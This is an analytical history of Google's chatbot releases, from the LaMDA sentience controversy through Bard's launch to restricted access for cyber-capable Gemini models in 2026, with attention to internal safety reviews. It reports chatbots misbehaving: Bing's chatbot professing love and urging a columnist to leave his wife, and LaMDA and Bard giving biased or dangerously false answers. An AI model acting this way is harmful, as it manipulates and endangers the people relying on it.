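Lemoine was more cautious in the internal document. He and his colleague cited LaMDA's creative use of language, its descriptions of feelings and what they called its rich inner life, but wrote that they could not say definitively whether it was sentient. He later told TechTarget that, scientifically, everything was still a working hypothesis. His one firm conclusion was that LaMDA was not the same kind of system as other large language models such as GPT-3 and Meena.

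Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that AI researchers widely agreed Lemoine was wrong. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Tiku that people learn their first language by connecting with caregivers, whereas language models learn by predicting missing words. She said people had not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind the models' output. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and writer, called the claim "nonsense on stilts". He compared language models to people playing Scrabble in a foreign language, who use words to score points without knowing what they mean. According to ZDNet's *Sentient?*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that LaMDA was not sentient "by any reasonable meaning of that term" and that she understood pretty well how it worked.

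These are good reasons not to infer sentience from fluent text, but they are weaker proof that LaMDA felt nothing. Bender and Marcus were mainly discussing whether the model understands language, and an animal can feel pain without understanding language. Mitchell knew how such systems work in general, but ZDNet noted that LaMDA's creators did not know which patterns of activity in the network produced its conversation. Still, Lemoine was making the extraordinary claim, and his critics had a simpler explanation for everything in the interview.

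Google said it had told Lemoine there was no evidence LaMDA was sentient "(and lots of evidence against it)". In comments to the Post and TechNewsWorld, Gabriel explained how such models imitate human conversation but did not describe any test for sentience. He added that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that Google knew of no one else who had made such wide-ranging claims about it.

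Some people who were not persuaded by Lemoine still thought machine sentience deserved study. DeepLearning.AI's *LaMDA Comes Alive?* saw no reason to believe that LaMDA was sentient but listed machine sentience among the "serious, persistent problems" in AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some uncertainty was reasonable because there are no precise, agreed criteria for consciousness. The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu wrote that if Lemoine was right, it would be a milestone in human history. Lemoine had asked Google to help develop a theory of sentience because none existed.

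Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team, thought the excitement distracted from more immediate problems. In *We Warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient* (2022), they recalled trying to warn the company of this risk.

Google's LaMDA researchers had also anticipated this. They wrote in their January paper that people extend social expectations to humanlike systems "even when explicitly aware that they are not human", and that users may confide in a chatbot that seems to confide in them. They warned that people could use the technology to deceive or manipulate others, or to imitate a particular individual. Nobody was trying to deceive Lemoine, though. He knew that LaMDA was a program, and testing it was his job. If he could become convinced that it was a person, a disclaimer at the top of the screen might not stop ordinary users from believing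 the same.

### The release that Lemoine said Google dropped

Lemoine told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Fox Business, that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its I/O conference in May 2022. He said the company decided against it after his conclusions began causing controversy internally.

The dates are consistent with Lemoine's account. Executives had his document in April, and Pichai spoke at I/O on May 11. The Post's story came a month later, so only the internal dispute could have influenced the decision. However, Pichai used the conference to announce AI Test Kitchen and promise gradual access, so Google had not abandoned outside access. If Google canceled a release, it was presumably wider or earlier than the app, and the Journal published no details about it from Lemoine.

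The following month he gave Futurism a different account, saying that Google had been "on the verge of releasing something in the fall of 2022" and then "deleted it", partly because of safety concerns he had raised. In his earlier account, the date was May and the reason was controversy over his conclusions. The dates could both be right if Google had planned to announce a product at I/O in May and release it in the fall, but Lemoine did not say so.

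Lemoine had raised safety concerns about LaMDA. He said that when he asked it for an impression of a Black man from Georgia, it suggested getting fried chicken and waffles. He also said it told him Muslims were more violent than Christians. He told Futurism that LaMDA had taken an instruction to help users with their needs as a reason to psychoanalyze them. Under the AI Principles, these faults would have been more ordinary grounds for delay than a claim of sentience. Prater reported that Google responded to the bias complaints by saying LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews.

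Lemoine is the only source for both versions of the canceled release. He had a motive to exaggerate his influence, but he was not simply attacking Google. He also credited the company with spending two years making the technology safer. In the Journal's report, Google repeated that his concerns lacked merit and that his disclosures broke its policies, but it neither confirmed nor denied that it had planned a release.

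Current and former employees told the Journal that Google executives were wary of public demos partly because of the Lemoine affair, and partly because of earlier arguments over bias and accuracy. Google still began opening AI Test Kitchen to the public about five weeks after it fired Lemoine. The public controversy cannot explain why the three demos were so narrow, because Google had already shown them in May.

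### Press coverage and outside access

When the app opened, many reporters introduced LaMDA as the chatbot from the Lemoine story. Engadget's headline called it "supposedly-sentient", and the Washington Examiner titled its article *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient* (2022). Gizmodo Australia joked that the demos did not include a "free me from my digital shackles" option. Android Police (2022) suggested that curious readers could sign up to see what had driven Lemoine to call LaMDA sentient, but the chat was limited to dogs, which made it a poor way to investigate his claim.

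Pichai was still answering questions about Lemoine's claim on September 6, at the Code conference in Beverly Hills. "LaMDA is not sentient by any stretch of the imagination", he said, according to *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘broken’ Google Voice assistant proves that A.I* (Robison, 2022). He was surprised by how big the story had become, and said that sentient AI was far off and might never arrive. He cited how "broken" Google Assistant still was in some cases as evidence. This was a weak argument, because Google had not released LaMDA in Assistant, and making mistakes does not rule out having feelings.

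Critics had objected to Google's secrecy before the Post's story. On May 22, Salon (2022) published a complaint that outsiders could not test LaMDA and that employees needed special permission to share results, which the article called "stealth research". After Lemoine went public, Margaret Mitchell told Tiku that companies should be open about their data so that people could trace a model's output back to its input, "not just for questions of sentience, but also biases and behavior". In the same story, Joelle Pineau of Meta AI said that work on large language models should not belong only to big companies and labs. Meta competed with Google, but it had opened its own model to academics, civil society and government organizations that May.

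An O'Reilly article made a more practical argument for access. Scientists normally check a result by reproducing it, but universities cannot rebuild models as large as LaMDA, so the nearest substitute is to let outside researchers question the original for free. Researchers could then have put Lemoine's questions to LaMDA hundreds of times, with and without the assumption that it was sentient, and counted the answers. This could have measured how far his questions had shaped the replies, though it would not have settled whether a machine can feel. Opening LaMDA to everyone would also have exposed many more people to a program that could persuade them it was afraid to die, which is a reason to have given researchers access first.

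## The launch of Bard after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Over the following weeks, Google's executives warned staff about the risks of moving too quickly but also reorganized teams to release AI products sooner. Less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA and could discuss almost any subject.

### The "code red" and faster reviews

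Google's first public response was cautious. On December 5, James Manyika, its senior vice president of technology and society, spoke at a conference about AI's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison 2022, *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating*).

At an all-hands meeting that month, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. CNBC first reported the exchange, and 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* noted that staff were especially concerned because Google already had similar technology. Executives replied that releasing LaMDA and other models too quickly could damage the brand, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Jeff Dean said that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup and had to be more cautious. He also cited the models' tendency to make things up. Pichai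 said the company had to be both bold and responsible.

These remarks support the view of Gaurav Nemade, the chatbot's former product manager, that Google held back because it worried about its reputation. The executives were answering their own staff within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so they had less time to refine their account than people who explained the delay years later. But Dean mentioned both reputation and accuracy, and his remarks do not show which mattered more.

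By December 21 the New York Times had reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, wrote that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products before its May conference. Moving safety staff onto product teams could have revealed problems earlier, but it could also have left fewer people free to object from outside those teams.

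The same report raised the familiar worry that a chatbot would draw people away from Google's ads, which had supplied more than 80% of the company's revenue the previous year. Until November, Google could avoid that problem by keeping LaMDA out of search, but withholding it no longer protected the advertising business once a rival offered a chatbot.

In January 2023, a second Times report, carried by Khaleej Times, described the new approach to risk. It drew on an internal slide presentation and people not authorized to speak. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned for several meetings and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search. A review council that included Dean had met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, including a third version of AI Test Kitchen.

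The presentation described three changes to how Google approved AI products:

- A fast-track process called the "Green Lane" pushed the employees who checked fairness and ethics to approve products sooner.
- Google would find ways for the teams building AI to conduct their own reviews.
- The company would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

A company can speed up reviews without lowering its standard, for instance by hiring more reviewers. Self-review is more worrying, because a team with a deadline has a reason to pass its own work. The third change was to the standard itself, and it is the best documentary evidence that Google decided to accept more risk after ChatGPT.

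In the slides, Google made accuracy, safety and the removal of misinformation priorities for a planned demonstration of chatbot search. It set a lower standard for other products, where it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output rather than prevent it. The report did not name Bard, so it is unclear which standard Google meant for it.

Google had reason to be careful, because its own analysis found that its tools for identifying hateful, toxic, sexual or violent content performed worse than people and, based on OpenAI's published figures, worse than OpenAI's tools. Lily Lin, a Google spokeswoman, told the Times that the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe".

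### Bard's announcement and the telescope error

Google announced Bard on February 6, 2023, in *An important next step on our AI journey* (Pichai, 2023), calling it an "experimental conversational AI service, powered by LaMDA". It opened Bard to "trusted testers" that day and promised wider access "in the coming weeks". Fortune (2023) described the launch as a response to the threat from ChatGPT.

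Google chose a lightweight version of LaMDA for Bard because it needed much less computing power and could therefore serve more people. Pichai said that outside feedback and internal testing would ensure that Bard's replies met a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness, but he gave no scores for any of them. In the 2022 LaMDA paper, which included groundedness among its measures, fine-tuning had affected safety more than model size did. Google published no comparable results for Bard.

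Google's first advertisement for Bard contained an error. The animation showed a user asking which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard replied, among other suggestions, that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers using the Very Large Telescope in Chile had done that in 2004. NASA had announced in September 2022 that Webb had taken its own first direct image of such a planet, and Bard may have garbled that news.

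Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, the day Google held an AI event in Paris. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 8% that day, cutting its market value by about $100 billion. Microsoft had presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, and investors were already comparing the two companies, so the mistake was probably not the only cause. Google said the mistake showed the importance of rigorous testing, which it was starting that week with its trusted testers.

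That answer was reasonable for the chatbot but weak for the advertisement, because Google's staff had chosen the reply it showed and a short search would have exposed the error. The mistake did trivial harm to the public but cost shareholders an enormous amount. Dean had described this kind of imbalance to staff, and it shows why a large company might hold back a chatbot whose mistakes were mostly harmless.

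CNBC reported that Pichai then asked employees to spend two to four hours testing Bard, and that the head of search, Prabhakar Raghavan, asked them to rewrite poor answers on subjects they knew well. Google instructed them not to describe Bard as a person or let it claim emotions or humanlike experiences. This rule addressed the behavior that had persuaded Blake Lemoine that LaMDA was sentient, though Google did not link the rule to him.

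### Bing's trouble in the same weeks

Microsoft's new Bing, which used a model from OpenAI, also had problems. In Microsoft's demonstration, it misstated figures from a clothing company's financial report. On February 16 the Times columnist Kevin Roose published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and the next day it limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It began to relax the limits within a week.

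AI Test Kitchen could hardly have revealed a failure like the one in Roose's long, personal conversation. Microsoft found the fault by letting outsiders talk freely with Bing's chatbot, which also exposed them to the fault. The company kept the chatbot open, whereas it had withdrawn Tay within about a day in 2016. A company could now survive a bad transcript, at least if the chatbot was new and the company promptly imposed limits.

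### Which limits Bard kept

Google opened a waitlist for Bard in the United States and Britain on March 21. Google's post *Try Bard and share your feedback* called it "an early experiment" and said that the "next critical step" was to get feedback from more people. Grace Chung had given the same reason for AI Test Kitchen the year before. The post also admitted that Bard could present false information confidently, and gave an example in which Bard got a houseplant's scientific name wrong.

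Bard kept several of the app's controls:

| Control | AI Test Kitchen, from August 2022 | Bard, at its March 2023 opening |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Waitlist, first for small groups in the US | Waitlist for adults in the US and Britain |
| Subjects | Three demos, with only dogs in the open chat | Almost anything, though Bard would not help with computer code |
| Conversation length | Five or six prompts in the dog chat | A cap on the number of exchanges |
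| Harmful content | Filters for words and phrases that broke Google's rules | Guardrails that made Bard decline some requests |
| Warning | Some replies might be inappropriate | "Experiment" label and a notice about inaccurate or offensive replies |
| Feedback | Ratings such as "offensive" and "untrue" | Thumbs up or down |

The main change was in the range of subjects. A waitlist reduces the number of people who see a bad reply, and a cap on exchanges prevents the longest and strangest conversations, but neither does much to prevent a bad answer to a single question about medicine or law. Restricting the chatbot to dogs had helped prevent such answers, and Google dropped that restriction without first trying an intermediate stage, such as a chatbot for a few harmless topics.

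Bard had two features that helped users check its answers themselves. It often offered several drafts of a reply, which made it easier to see that the wording was not fixed, and it had a "Google it" button that led to ordinary search results.

Google quickly loosened the remaining limits. In April it let Bard write code. On May 10, seven weeks after the first outside users joined the waitlist, Google ended the waitlist and opened Bard in more than 180 countries and territories. It also moved the chatbot from LaMDA to a newer model, PaLM 2. Bard launched in the European Union only in July because regulators had raised privacy questions. Google began running Bard on its Gemini models that December and renamed the chatbot Gemini in February 2024.

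Google released Bard in short stages, first to trusted testers, then to people on a waitlist in two countries, and then to most of the world. Google did not name a result at any stage that Bard had to achieve before the next group could join, and it had not named one for LaMDA either.

### The employees' warnings

In April 2023 Bloomberg published an investigation, also carried by The Star, based on internal messages and interviews with 18 current and former employees. One employee who had tested Bard before its public opening called it a "pathological liar". Another tester wrote that when asked how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee had posted a message, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, that called Bard worse than useless and asked Google not to launch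 it.

Bloomberg's most serious allegation came from people familiar with the review process, who said that Jen Gennai, the leader of the Responsible Innovation team, had overruled a risk evaluation by members of her own team. They had submitted it in March, saying that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai had also been one of the two executives who dismissed Lemoine's claims.

Gennai disputed the account. She said the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. Those leaders decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate, with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google also said it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI Principles.

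In both versions, reviewers raised serious risks and people above them let the launch go ahead. The versions disagree about whether Gennai suppressed the reviewers' conclusion or passed it up to people entitled to reject it. Only the documents could settle that, and Google did not publish them. Senior leaders may have had good reasons to disagree with the reviewers, but they were also under the most pressure to answer ChatGPT.

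Bloomberg also reported that Google scored its products in several categories to measure whether they were ready for release, which the company had never told the public. Products still needed 100% on child safety, but Gennai had told employees in December that they might not need 99% on fairness and that 80 or 85% might be enough. Outsiders do not know how Google calculated these percentages or what it had required earlier. Her remark is still evidence that Google was willing to accept less fairness in order to move faster, even though fairness was one of the two principles executives had cited when they refused to release Meena.

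### Did Google lower its bar?

Google defended the launch by telling the Wall Street Journal that the conditions for release change and that it continually reassesses them. It said that with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted to get Bard to testers even though Bard was imperfect. Google had told the testers about the flaws.

By March 2023, millions of people had used ChatGPT, and many had learned that a chatbot can be fluent and wrong. A false answer from Bard was therefore less likely to deceive them than the same answer from LaMDA would have been in 2021. Withholding Bard would also have done less good than withholding LaMDA, because people could already use other unreliable chatbots.

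Market excitement does not make a chatbot's diving advice any safer. Google could have answered the criticism by publishing test results that showed Bard was better than the LaMDA it had kept back, but it published none. Telling testers about the flaws is a fair defense when they have volunteered to look for faults. It is a weaker defense for a release to the general public in 180 countries, some of whom would skip the notice, and it does not protect people who receive a false answer secondhand. An employee told Bloomberg that leaders hoped the public would forgive a product's shortcomings if Google called it an experiment, which suggests that the label protected the company as well as its users.

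The "recalibrate" slide, Gennai's remark about fairness and the overruled or outvoted reviewers make it likely that Google lowered its standard for release. It is unclear by how much, because Google had never published the earlier standard and Bard still had filters, a cap on conversations and a gradual rollout.

### What the 2025 AI Principles kept and removed

Google replaced the 2018 principles on February 4, 2025. News coverage focused on the deletion of a list of applications that Google had promised not to pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated international norms and technologies likely to cause overall harm. Manyika and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, cited global competition for leadership in AI as one reason for the revision.

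The new text has three headings, on bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. In it, Google still promises "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" to reduce harmful outcomes and avoid unfair bias. The text also keeps a comparison of benefits and risks. In 2018 Google had said that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. In 2025 it committed to developing and deploying AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

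The revision removed the promise to test AI in "constrained environments" in appropriate cases, which was the part of the 2018 text that came closest to describing AI Test Kitchen. It also removed a promise to design systems to be "appropriately cautious". Neither promise had required Google to delay any particular product, so the practical loss is small, though critics lost a sentence they could cite against a hasty launch.

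Google has since described its procedures in more detail than its principles. Google (2026) wrote that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, and that the company monitors products after launch using automated systems, human reviewers and user feedback. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023.

### The limits on Gemini 4 Carbon

By late 2025 Google was releasing its chatbot models with little hesitation. Fortune (2025) reported that it put Gemini 3 into search and many of its other products on the first day, and contrasted this with the tentative release of the first Gemini in 2023. In 2026, however, Google restricted several models because hackers could misuse them. That July Google DeepMind (2026) limited 3.5 Flash Cyber, which finds and repairs security flaws, to governments and trusted partners because of its "dual-use nature", meaning that attackers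 could use the same capabilities as defenders.

Google similarly restricted access to Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable model at the time. When it announced the model on October 28, 2026, only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it. Google planned to add other partners through its Fairwind Program, which has more than 650 members, including governments and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Cornelißen's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Applicants undergo background checks, and members must log their employees' use and may not share access. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says that models that help people find and fix vulnerabilities can be "an equally powerful threat" in the wrong hands.

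Google also said it was taking a deliberately cautious approach, took part in voluntary testing of new models by the US government, and wanted to adjust its safeguards before a general release. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Google promised that release "as soon as possible", after gathering feedback.

The restriction lasted 13 days. On November 10, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers needed a subscription to AI Ultra, which costs at least $100 a month in the US, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). Google gave no date for access on cheaper plans. It had also released its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, to security partners first, on September 30, and to a wider public 13 days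 later, on October 13.

This was a more specific use of restricted access than AI Test Kitchen. Google named the danger and gave the model first to the people best placed to reduce it by repairing software before attackers could use similar tools. It is doubtful that 13 days is enough, since large organizations often take longer than that to install repairs. Google did not say what the defenders found in that time or what result would have made it wait.

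Google published many more test results for Carbon than it had for Bard. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists scores of 88.2% for finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on a test of whether vulnerabilities can be exploited. Google ran those tests without the model's guardrails. The results show why Google might worry about misuse, but not how well the released version would refuse an attacker.

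Google also lost little by delaying Carbon. The model ranked first on a leading independent index, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so Google gave up two weeks of wider sales of a product that rivals had nearly matched. Anthropic had already restricted its own Mythos model to selected defenders, as Cornelißen pointed out. That example made it easier for Google to hold back in 2026 than in 2023, when its main rival had already opened its chatbot to everyone.
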